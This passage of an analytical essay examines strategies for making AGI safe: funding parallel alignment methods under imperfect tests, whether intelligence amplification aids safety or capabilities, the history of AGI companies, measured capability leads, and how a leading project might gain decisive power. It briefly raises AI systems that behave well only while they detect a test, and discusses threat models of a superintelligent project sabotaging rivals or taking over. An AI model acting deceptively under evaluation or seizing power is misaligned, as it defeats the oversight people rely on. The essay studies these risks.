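Paying for several methods is expensive if only one of them ends up in use. In a study for the US Air Force, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, the economist Richard Nelson (1959) concluded that the case for funding several is clearest when engineers want a large technical advance, don't know which approach is best, and can build prototypes for much less than the finished system. He published a fuller analysis in 1961.

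Suppose the Air Force has several designs for an aircraft. All would do the job, but their final costs vary unpredictably, with a standard deviation of $100 million. A prototype costs $20 million and reveals what the finished aircraft would cost. Building two prototypes and finishing the cheaper design saves $56 million on average, before the cost of the extra prototype, compared with building only one. A third saves another $28 million, but a fourth saves only $18 million, less than it costs, so the Air Force should stop at three. If prototypes cost $5 million each, it should build ten. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) likewise found, in a simulation where the value of each attempt was uncertain, that the best number of attempts falls as each one becomes more expensive.

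All of the savings come from what the Air Force learns from the prototypes. If they were less informative, so that the predicted costs varied by only $50 million, it should build just two. If it learned nothing from them, building a second would waste money.

The bomb project met Nelson's first two conditions but not the third, because its alternatives were full-sized factories that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Groves paid for them anyway, partly to save time. If two methods each take two years and have a 50 percent chance of success, trying both gives a 75 percent chance, but it may take four years to try them one after the other and only two to try them at once. An AGI project in a hurry could use the same argument.

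### Testing a bomb and testing alignment

An AGI project could copy much of what the Manhattan Project did. One director could fund several alignment methods, keep a few people on unpopular ideas, bring in engineers who expect things to go wrong, and reassign everyone quickly when a method fails. But the Manhattan Project's scientists could tell when a method had failed by weighing the uranium-235, counting the neutrons and seeing whether the bomb went off. There is no accepted test of whether a superhuman system is aligned, and a system that detected a test might behave well only until it ended.

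The scientists did face one danger that they couldn't safely test. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Hans Bethe and others calculated that this was practically impossible, and they were right. They could calculate it because physicists already understood the relevant reactions fairly well, and no comparable theory exists for alignment. Even good physicists could get such calculations badly wrong. In 1954 Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that was about two and a half times as powerful as expected because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing.

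If the test is poor, having several methods can be worse than having one. Suppose each alignment method has a 20 percent chance of being sound. A project tests either one method or five independent ones, then launches an AGI using a method that passes, chosen at random if several do. Sound methods always pass, but some unsound ones do too.

| Unsound methods that pass the test | One method: sound launch | One method: unsound launch | Five methods: sound launch | Five methods: unsound launch |
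|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| 10 percent | 20% | 8% | 58% | 23% |
| 50 percent | 20% | 40% | 33% | 66% |

With a perfect test, the extra methods help a great deal. If half of the unsound methods pass the test, the extra methods raise the chance of a sound launch from 20 to 33 percent, but they also raise the chance of an unsound one from 40 to 66 percent. Both chances rise because at least one of the five methods almost always passes, so the project almost always launches.

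This assumes that the project launches as soon as it has a method that passes, and a careful director would ask for more evidence. A better test would also reduce the risk. With five methods, cutting the share of unsound ones that pass from 50 to 10 percent lowers the chance of an unsound launch from 66 to 23 percent. Groves could pay for every promising route because he would find out which ones worked, but the director of an AGI project would need to spend much of the money on finding out which methods were sound.

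## Whether more human brainpower helps safety or capabilities more

Finding out which alignment methods are sound is hard intellectual work, and broad cultivation would produce more people able to do it. But those people would choose their own jobs, and the companies building AGI can usually pay much more than a safety charity. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That year Stephen McAleese, a writer who tracks the size of the safety field, estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety.

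Critics of broad cultivation say that the people whose abilities it develops will work for whoever recruits them, and that most will make AI more powerful. They may be right about where most people go, but that alone doesn't make broad cultivation harmful. For example, if 20,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on alignment, and 900 of 1,000 newcomers choose capabilities, the capabilities field grows by 4.5 percent and the alignment field by 10 percent. To show harm, the critics also have to show that capabilities research makes better use of its newcomers than alignment research does.

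### Red and Blue research

*HIA and X-risk part 2* lists every reason Benson-Tilsen can think of why human intelligence amplification, his own field, might increase the risk from AGI. He considers gains of 30 or 50 IQ points, available to everyone, so he can't answer objections by promising that only good people will get them. As a rough rule, he judges amplification by whether it speeds up safer kinds of work more than dangerous ones.

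He divides capabilities research into "Red" and "Blue". Red researchers take ideas that already work and scale them up in large training runs. Blue researchers look for new ideas. He thinks Red research is more likely to set off an intelligence explosion at any given moment, while Blue research does more to bring AGI closer in the long run.

Blue research would gain most directly from extra brainpower because it mainly needs difficult ideas, whereas Red research also needs chips, electricity and money. Blue research also offers ambitious technical puzzles that many very clever people enjoy and can work on alone. It is harder to regulate too, because a regulator would struggle even to define what to forbid. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its power supply and heat, but a Blue researcher may need only an ordinary computer and some colleagues to talk to.

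Red research would gain indirectly, through recruitment. Its companies offer high pay and status, and could deliberately recruit the most gifted young people. People have kept joining the field despite years of public warnings, so Benson-Tilsen sees little reason to expect the next generation to stay away. He also suggests that the companies might hurry because they fear that cleverer people would replace or stop them.

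Regulators would probably gain less than either. Much of their work is explaining the danger, negotiating, and waiting for people to come to terms with it, and most of the people they must persuade would already be too old for amplification to help. Suppose AGI is 20 years away and thinking takes up 90 percent of that time, while a treaty to stop it would take 15 years, with thinking taking up only 20 percent. If added brainpower doubles the speed of thinking, AGI takes 11 years and the treaty takes 13.5. The treaty would then come two and a half years after AGI instead of five years before it.

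Benson-Tilsen calls this "regulatory escape" and compares it to tax evasion and media piracy. He adds that society's ways of persuading, supporting and punishing people developed around people of present ability and might work badly on much cleverer ones. This answers the reversal test by giving a reason the present level of intelligence might be the safest. But it is a better argument against a sudden jump than against a slow rise, since schools, courts and governments could adapt to a population that gained a few IQ points each generation.

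### How alignment could speed up and still lose

Alignment also needs difficult ideas, perhaps more than any other field, so by the same reasoning it should benefit greatly from more brainpower. Benson-Tilsen gives two reasons why this may not be enough.

Alignment research is behind capabilities research. A team that wants to build an aligned AGI must make most of the same capabilities advances as a careless team, and solve alignment as well. Suppose AGI is 20 years away at the present pace and a solution to alignment is 40. If more brainpower doubles the speed of both, AGI comes in 10 years and alignment in 20. AGI still arrives first, and everyone has ten fewer years to find another way to avoid a bad outcome. In this example, alignment would have to speed up more than twice as much as capabilities to be solved before AGI arrives.

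The second is that adding people may help alignment less than capabilities. A capabilities researcher can try an idea on a working system and see whether the system improves, and a new training method can often be combined with many existing designs. Alignment researchers can't yet study the systems they worry about most. Their findings often rule out a kind of solution, and everyone must then understand those findings before looking elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen compares this to P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians have proved that certain families of strategies can't settle it, and a newcomer who doesn't know these results will probably waste time on one of those strategies.

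He concludes that alignment benefits most from a few extremely clever people, while capabilities research can also use many who are merely quite clever. If so, some methods of broad cultivation are safer than others. Longer schooling for everyone would mostly produce more quite clever people. Scholarships for Olympiad medallists would help people who are already exceptional and could start work soon, so by this argument, the scholarships look better than most of the alternatives.

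But Benson-Tilsen's description of alignment fits theoretical work on future systems better than it fits the field as a whole. Researchers who monitor current models or study their internal workings can run many experiments in parallel. People disagree about whether such work will carry over to a superintelligence, and therefore about how much ordinary talent could contribute to alignment.

### Whether cleverer people would see the danger

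Benson-Tilsen doesn't draw an overall conclusion from his list. He thinks many of the reasons are untrue or misleading as stated, though some give him "real pause". He says he wrote them down partly to learn how to do amplification well.

He had already given some replies in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. One is his usual answer to obstacles, that if society steers clever people into dangerous work, fixing that may take more brainpower too. He sometimes doubts the sincerity of people who raise the objection without trying to fix whatever makes society misuse its talent. That is unfair, because a person can see that talent is being misused and object to adding more of it without knowing how to fix the misuse.

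Benson-Tilsen also replies that smarter capabilities researchers might stop. Hardly any of them want to kill everyone, and people find it harder to fool themselves about a danger they vividly understand. Most adults would recoil from a needle that had just been in an infected patient, even though they can't see the virus, because they know what it could do. He hopes that very clever people would feel the same way about AGI. Even those who didn't might lose heart if many obviously more able people told them to stop.

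The evidence so far is mixed. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, turned to safety research. In May of that year, both signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too, but their companies kept developing AI. A researcher can take the danger seriously and still work on AGI because they think someone worse will build it if they don't.

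One commenter under the second post argued that intelligence does little for strategic judgement, because almost none of the people cleverer than him were working on the risk from AI. Assuming his own IQ was 145, he first guessed that there were about 11 million such people, then gave estimates from 1 million to 7.5 million after other readers questioned the number. Benson-Tilsen replied that strategic judgement probably needs both high intelligence and other, unknown traits, so people with those traits would still benefit a lot from more intelligence. This is plausible, but the gains would then depend on traits that nobody yet knows how to measure or increase.

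### Power without restraint

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a more general version of the objection in 2008. Like Benson-Tilsen, they thought it was easier to do great harm than great good, and they added that scientific progress makes weapons of mass destruction steadily easier to produce. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science, so it would put such weapons within reach of more people before anyone had made those people less likely to use them. They saw this as a reason against cognitive enhancement unless it came with wide-ranging moral enhancement, which they thought was possible in principle but probably a long way off. They granted that there were also reasons in favour of cognitive enhancement, and they did not try to decide which reasons were stronger.

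The argument depends on a very small minority. Suppose one person in ten million would kill everyone if they could. The chance that at least one such person has the means is about 0.1 percent if 10,000 people have the means, and 63 percent if 10 million do. Halving the share of would-be killers only lowers the 63 percent to 39 percent, which is why Persson and Savulescu thought moral enhancement would have to reach nearly everyone.

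Elizabeth Fenton replied in 2010 that Persson and Savulescu could not get moral enhancement without the scientific progress they feared. She thought they had exaggerated the risks of cognitive enhancement and underestimated how much it could help humanity survive. They answered that even a slight risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight. The philosopher John Harris argued in 2011 that reasoning is itself a means of moral improvement, because many prejudices rest on false beliefs that people can learn to correct.

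Harris's reply works better for racism than for mass murder, since a poisoner may have no false beliefs about poison. With AGI, however, mistakes may be a bigger problem than malice. If Benson-Tilsen is right about how hard alignment is, a kind and honest researcher who wrongly thinks a system is safe could do as much damage as a murderer. Better judgement might prevent that, but making people kinder wouldn't. Benson-Tilsen's own version of the argument compares enhanced people to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. One of his readers called this the strongest argument against amplification, because the first methods would probably aim at IQ, which has tests, rather than wisdom, which doesn't.

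### Differential progress

If some knowledge protects people and some endangers them, it makes sense to speed up work on the protective kind. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* traces this idea to the Mohists of ancient China, who tried to make aggressive war impractical by teaching cities how to defend themselves.

Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in 2002 for trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He thought that someone would nearly always evade a total ban on a profitable technology, but that people could still influence the order in which inventions arrive, so that, for example, a vaccine comes before the weapon it protects against.

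Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended this to ideas of every kind. They call for prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing progress, in a definition quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*. For AI, this means work on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety should outpace work on capability. But if safety work starts behind, it can speed up more than capability work and still finish later. In the earlier example, if alignment became 50 percent faster and capabilities 20 percent faster, alignment would take about 27 years and AGI about 17.

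A funder also has to know which knowledge is protective and which is dangerous. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that people can reliably tell in advance. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, for example, but may make a country feel freer to strike first. Some well-informed people tell him that brain implants are obviously protective because they could help humans keep up with AI, and others tell him they are obviously dangerous because a government or company could use them to control people. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he says that intelligence augmentation in general might help against a rogue superintelligence but might also create new risks of misuse.

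Opinions about which technologies are protective can change. In 2002, Bostrom listed intelligence augmentation, surveillance and superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting. He included superintelligence because he thought it could help protect the world from dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective.

In another example, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed staff of the Singularity Institute in 2011. They were reluctant to publish anything of general use for building AGI. Karnofsky thought they could safely prove their ability in "benign areas, such as speech recognition and language translation programs". Six years later, Google researchers who were mainly trying to improve machine translation invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large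 language models.

Safety research can have the same effect. Nielsen, like many people, thinks some of it has plausibly brought superintelligence closer. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and developers train it to produce the kind those people prefer. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as a step towards alignment. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. The method then helped make ChatGPT a success. Christiano has defended the work as good on balance, partly because he thinks others would soon have developed something similar.

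The distinction between safety and capabilities work is still useful despite Nielsen's doubts. Flame-retardant building materials clearly reduce risk, and it is hard to argue that a test for deception in AI systems is as dangerous as a larger training run. He advises continually re-evaluating each line of work and asking independent people with different views.

He also explains why the market won't do this on its own. After three de Havilland Comets, among the first jet airliners, crashed within a year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft because passengers could see the danger. Companies have much less reason to prevent harm that is distant, hard to measure or spread over everyone. A funder of broad cultivation could partly make up for this by also paying for good jobs in safety, so that the people it trains have an alternative to capabilities work.

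### The community around the Singularity Institute

One group tried to make people think better in the hope that this would make AI safer. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, when he still wanted to build AI quickly. After he changed his mind, he needed colleagues who understood the danger but had trouble finding them.

Zack Davis (2025), a long-standing member of the community, has published transcripts in which some members recall its past. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the institute, recalls that people kept making basic errors of reasoning when Yudkowsky tried to discuss AI with them. She says he decided to improve their thinking first, expecting that they would then see the danger for themselves. These are recollections by insiders with strong opinions, but they fit what Yudkowsky did. From 2006 he wrote hundreds of essays on probability, bias and clear thinking,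 and in 2009 he started the website LessWrong, which at first did not allow discussion of AI risk.

The institute spent most of its first twelve years building a movement in this way. From 2006 it also held an annual Singularity Summit, where researchers and investors could meet. When Karnofsky interviewed its staff in 2011, it was spending about $500,000 a year. Peter Thiel, a technology investor, had given half that amount over the previous year. Yudkowsky, the best paid of the staff listed, earned about $80,000, and some fellows received only room and board.

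Its president, Michael Vassar, wanted to go further and organise good thinkers to work on problems beyond AI. He proposed a Persistent Problems Group, in which recognised experts would work out what the research showed on confusing subjects such as nutrition. A colleague understood that the group would also free promising young scientists from teaching and grant applications. This plan was close to broad cultivation, but it still needed funding. Vassar left the institute in 2012 and co-founded MetaMed, a company that reviewed medical research for individual patients and closed after about three years.

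Efforts to teach judgement lasted longer. After a "Rationality Bootcamp" in the summer of 2011, members of the community founded the Center for Applied Rationality in 2012 to run workshops on clear thinking. Attendees reported some improvements a year later, but the centre had no comparison group, so the workshops may not have caused the improvements. In 2016 Salamon, one of the founders, announced that the centre would concentrate on helping people who might reduce the risk from AI.

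By then the institute had sold the Singularity Summit, turned to research and become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### What the community produced

These people contributed a great deal to alignment research. In 2014 Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, both at the institute, published a research agenda that called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. Nielsen quotes it as an early statement of the problem. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, brought many of the community's concerns to a much larger audience. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, then at the institute, was lead author of an influential paper on how a trained system might acquire goals its developers never intended. He now does safety research at Anthropic.

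But the same community also helped the companies that build AGI. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel at Webmind and won a prize from the institute's Canadian branch, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, records that Hassabis met Thiel through Yudkowsky's annual conference. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reports that Hassabis then won Thiel's interest at a party by talking about chess, after a year of preparation. Thiel invested about $2.25 million, more than four times what the institute spent in a year.

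Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, took a similar path. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent days looking for someone who could refute its ideas, found nobody and became a donor. He later bought about 1 percent of DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. After years of scepticism about the institute, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017, when the foundation he ran gave OpenAI $30 million in the hope of making it safer.

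Some AGI staff also came from the community. In 2011 the institute was pleased to tell Karnofsky that Google had hired a friend of the community for its AGI team, and cited this as evidence that outsiders took the institute's ideas seriously. In the same interview, the institute worried about publishing anything useful to AGI builders.

The influence on motives is harder to document. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) credits Yudkowsky with shaping Thiel's early AI investments and inspiring one of DeepMind's founders, and links Thiel's talks with Altman about DeepMind to the origins of OpenAI. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He was partly teasing a critic, and it suits him to suggest that his opponents helped start the race, but he was in a position to know why he and his colleagues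 became interested in AGI.

### Why one community can't settle the question

Nobody knows what would have happened without the institute. Hassabis was a persuasive founder and might have found another investor within months, or he might have given up, since few investors in 2010 were interested in AGI. The deep-learning breakthrough of 2012 came from researchers in Toronto who did not depend on LessWrong. If the community brought AGI forward by a few weeks, a modest contribution to alignment would probably outweigh that, but the contribution would have to be much larger to outweigh five years.

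The value of the alignment research is just as uncertain, because nobody has yet tried to align a superintelligence. *The Problem*, the institute's 2025 introduction to the subject, says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. People who think today's methods are on the right track would give the community much more credit for its alignment research.

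It was also a poor test of broad cultivation because, besides making people think better, the institute attracted ambitious people who already liked computers and told them that AGI would be the most important invention in history. Naturally, some of them wanted to build it. A mathematics scholarship or a better school doesn't come with that message, so its effect on capabilities could be smaller, although it would also send fewer people into alignment.

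Careers would be a better guide. A funder with more good applicants than scholarships could choose among equally qualified ones by lottery. Ten years later, it could count how many winners and losers were working on capabilities and how many on safety.

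## Whether one project can gain and keep a lead

People who worried about AGI started several of the companies building it because they wanted to build it before someone they trusted less did. This strategy applies the single-project argument, and it works only if the trusted project gains a lead and keeps it long enough either to slow down and work on alignment or to stop others from building something dangerous.

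### How the companies began

DeepMind started in London in 2010, when hardly any company was openly trying to build AGI. Google bought it in 2014, which gave DeepMind far more money and computing power but also put the leading AGI project under the control of one very large company. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, was among those who disliked this.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost definitely no, in which case it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In the email, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". A longer extract in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* shows that he hoped to recruit many of the top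 50 or so researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the staff would get the sort of pay they could expect at a start-up.

OpenAI opened that December. Fortune (2026) reports that in April 2026 Musk testified in his lawsuit against the company and traced its origin to a clash with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. Musk was accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission, so he had a reason to make its origins sound noble. But Altman's email, written at the time, supports his account of the fear of Google.

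The founders soon had similar fears about each other. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that they shared his concern that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" (The Tech Emails Files, from court exhibits). For the same reason, they objected to a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Musk left OpenAI's board the following year.

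OpenAI also needed more money than a charity could easily raise. According to Fortune (2024), Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion so that OpenAI wouldn't look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. Musk wrote in a later email that the work needed billions of dollars a year immediately, "or forget it". In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and raised $1 billion from Microsoft.

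To avoid a race, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. The promise could in principle turn several projects into one, but only if someone at OpenAI decides that a rival is close enough and careful enough.

The next split came from inside OpenAI, when Dario Amodei and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021, hoping to put more emphasis on safety. Musk started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The founding statement on Safe Superintelligence's website says that keeping safety ahead of capabilities will let the company "scale in peace". Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 the company still had no product, while investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion and xAI at about $51 billion.

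So after DeepMind, each attempt to create a trusted builder added a rival. Safe Superintelligence competes mainly for staff, money and chips, but the others all release models that compete with OpenAI's. There might have been many rivals anyway. Google, Facebook and the Chinese company Baidu already had large AI laboratories in 2015, and more companies would probably have entered once deep learning became profitable.

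But the pattern is a problem for anyone who hopes that funding one careful team will be enough. People who agree that AGI is dangerous often disagree about whom to trust with it, and those who lose the argument can leave. General Groves could keep uranium from anyone who wanted to start a second bomb project, but OpenAI had no similar way to stop departing researchers from starting rival projects, and investors were eager to fund them.

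### Measured leads

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, held the top place for 352 days. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 different models took the top place. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for as long as 100 days.

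The seven-week figure is for a single model, though, and a company can replace its own model. A later table from Epoch AI shows that the lead passed from one company to another only nine times in that period. OpenAI held it for about 80 percent of the days between February 2024, when Anthropic first took the lead, and June 2026, when Anthropic most recently took it. Three times, OpenAI led for six or seven months in a row. A single project can therefore lead for much longer than seven weeks, although Google or Anthropic overtook OpenAI every time.

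The size of a lead is also a poor guide to how long it will last. The best scores have been rising by about 14 points a year. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, while the best model from any other company scored 155.9, so OpenAI appeared to be about five months ahead. Anthropic drew level 47 days later with Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is slightly behind GPT-5.5 Pro in Epoch AI's earlier table and 0.8 points ahead in the later one, and both differences are well within the margin of error.

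OpenAI's five-month lead in public scores may never have been real, because companies sometimes hold back their best models. In April, Anthropic was already holding back one called Mythos Preview. When AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested that model, it recorded one of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability. A project that slows down because public scores put it five months ahead may find that its rival already had an equally good model and hadn't released it.

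Companies with no hope of leading matter too, because some publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. To estimate how far open models trailed closed ones on each day, Epoch AI took that day's best open model and found the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better. The table gives this estimate and some others.

| Leader and follower | Period | Lead | Estimate by |
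|---|---|---|---|
| Closed over open-weight models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Closed over open-weight models, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Closed over open-weight models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| American over Chinese models, general ability | from 2023 | 7 months on average, never under 4 | Epoch AI |

The figure of four months is probably too low. It rises to six if the open model must score higher than the closed one. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. The gap also shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's previous estimate of the general gap was three months, so that gap has grown slightly, whereas AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking had been six to ten months for earlier models.

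A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in capability. AISI's estimate rests on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026. CAISI, AISI's counterpart in the American government, found it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. But a trailing project's model can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which researchers used GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

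Some well-known figures make the American lead over China look much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap has closed almost completely. The Next Web (2026) puts the gap at 2.7 percent, based on scores of 1,503 for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one in the Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. That percentage appears to be the 39-point difference divided by 1,464, which means very little because these scores have no natural zero. Under the usual formula, a 39-point difference means voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time.

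That gap is narrow, but it measures which answers people prefer, and many voters ask questions that both models can answer well. Epoch AI's index includes much harder tests, so it is the better guide to who might build AGI first. On that index, the Chinese company Moonshot was a little over four months behind in July 2026, when its Kimi K3 scored between OpenAI's best models of February and March.

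### How a small lead could become decisive

These measurements come from a period when people still directed most AI research. If AI systems take over that work, a lead of weeks could matter much more. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note published as work in progress, describes the extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI uses it for AI research and quickly reaches superintelligence. The project then becomes, in effect, a world government, able to automate almost the entire economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed, or sabotage anyone else trying to build superintelligence.

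Suppose AI makes research ten times faster once a project reaches a certain level, and the leader gets there seven weeks before its nearest rival. In those seven weeks the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 70 weeks at the old speed. Then the rival speeds up too, and seven weeks later it reaches the position the leader held when the rival sped up. The leader's advantage in capability has grown tenfold, but the leader still has only seven weeks to use it.

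The result can be different if each improvement also speeds up the next one, as in Good's intelligence explosion. If the first round of improvement takes four weeks and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the whole series takes eight weeks. A leader with a seven-week head start reaches the physical limit when its rival has been going for one week. If the first round takes 26 weeks, the series takes a year, and with the same head start the leader finishes its fourth round after the rival has finished its second. A lead of a few weeks is decisive by itself only if the explosion also takes a few weeks.

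According to Forethought, a project can gain an overwhelming advantage if its progress is fast, continues for long enough, and doesn't rely on outsiders. At present, AGI companies depend on outsiders for nearly everything physical. Most of their advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, which use machines that only one Dutch company makes. Even if a superintelligence could quickly design a better chip, it would still have to wait for someone to manufacture it.

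The leader must also keep its secrets. A rival that steals the finished model starts from the same place as the leader, and rivals can often get much of the benefit without stealing anything. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and hid their raw reasoning from users. Its lead in this method ended four months later, in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored above both models on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek also published an account of how it had trained R1.

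A private company must also contend with its own government, which has police and soldiers. Forethought thinks a company is less likely than a state to turn AGI into world power, because its government can watch it and take it over once it becomes alarmingly strong. A donor who funds a company because they trust its founders may therefore be funding a project that politicians will end up running.

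Whoever is in charge must also be willing to act. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own, with help from spies at Los Alamos. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before then, but their government didn't. That four-year lead was far longer than any in the table above, yet the United States neither stopped its main rival nor persuaded it to accept international control of the bomb. A superintelligence might offer gentler ways of stopping a rival than a nuclear attack. If it doesn't, well-meaning people may not use the lead they raced to get, though less scrupulous people may.

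### Evidence and doubts in 2026

AGI companies now report that AI systems do a growing share of their research. If this were already giving the leader a self-reinforcing advantage, the best scores on Epoch AI's index should be accelerating, with one company pulling away. Those scores have risen at a steady rate since September 2024, and the lead has continued to change hands. This is only weak evidence about the future. The index has an arbitrary scale, so equal gains may not be equally important, and the effect might be small until AI systems can do nearly all of the work.

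In 2023 TechCrunch obtained an Anthropic fundraising document predicting that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. xAI's record gives this some support. In July 2025, two years after xAI launched, its Grok 4 was about three months behind the best model on Epoch AI's index. A year later, Grok 4.5 was about seven months behind. But Moonshot did better, and none of the leading companies has pulled away from the others. At most, the prediction describes a small group getting ahead of the rest, while the argument depends on there being a single leader.

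Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher and the author of a book on existential risk, doubts that AI research will accelerate that sharply. In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he said that self-improving AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. He thinks the outcome depends largely on what progress requires. If researchers can reach superintelligence by making small changes to current designs and keeping what works, AI systems may soon be able to do this very quickly. But progress may require rare creative ideas, such as the original idea of neural networks, which AI systems haven't yet shown they can produce.

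Ord adds that a newly trained superintelligence might resemble a brilliant new graduate. It would learn faster than anyone, but it would know little about running a particular company or dealing with a political crisis, and some of that experience takes years to acquire. He guesses that this could delay its mastery of senior jobs by six months to 20 years, depending on the job. With a delay like that, a rival a few months behind would have its own superintelligence before the leader could do much with the first one.

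The delay could be shorter if many copies pooled their experience or practised in simulations, as Ord recognises. It also matters less for some jobs, such as hacking. A system doesn't need to understand a company's culture to break into its computers, and models are already good at hacking. The leader might be able to cripple its rivals' projects long before it could run an economy.

Ord's median date for AI capable of taking over the world is 2038, but he can't rule out that it will arrive in nine months. A funder who shares that uncertainty can't rule out or count on one project gaining a decisive lead.

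### Proposals for a national project

A government could give its companies a longer lead by merging them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are weeks or months apart, but if they were combined into one project, its main rival would be China, which has been about seven months behind on average. The merged project could also use all three companies' computers and staff.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first, with long-term contracts for leading AI and data-centre companies and priority access to supplies. Critics complained that the commission offered little evidence that China was running a comparable programme, and an American one might well lead China to start one.

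The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, sounds similar but has a different purpose. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, and it directs the Department of Energy to combine government supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research in areas such as energy and materials. The mission doesn't make anyone the country's sole AGI builder, and it spreads government help among rivals. The department signed agreements with 24 organisations that December, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

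Two years after the commission's report, those rivals were still separate and releasing competing models within days of each other. Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will take over in some form by 2027 or 2028, but most of that work remains to be done.

Forethought prefers a government project to a private one in the world-government scenario, because companies have no experience of governing political power. But it would rather a coalition of democracies ran the project than the United States alone, so that the other members could resist if one government became authoritarian. A coalition could also include every country that the chip industry depends on, which would leave outsiders with less leverage. Forethought would make the arrangement temporary, since people could design a better one later with AGI's help.

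### Why rivals might sabotage the leader

A national project would also be an obvious target. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one country seems about to build superintelligence, its rivals have good reason to stop it, because they will be at its mercy if the project succeeds, and everyone may die if its makers lose control. The rivals could begin by spying and secretly interfering with training runs, and go as far as attacking power plants and data centres.

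Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already discourages any country from openly seeking dominance, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. They want governments to make the threat clearer and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

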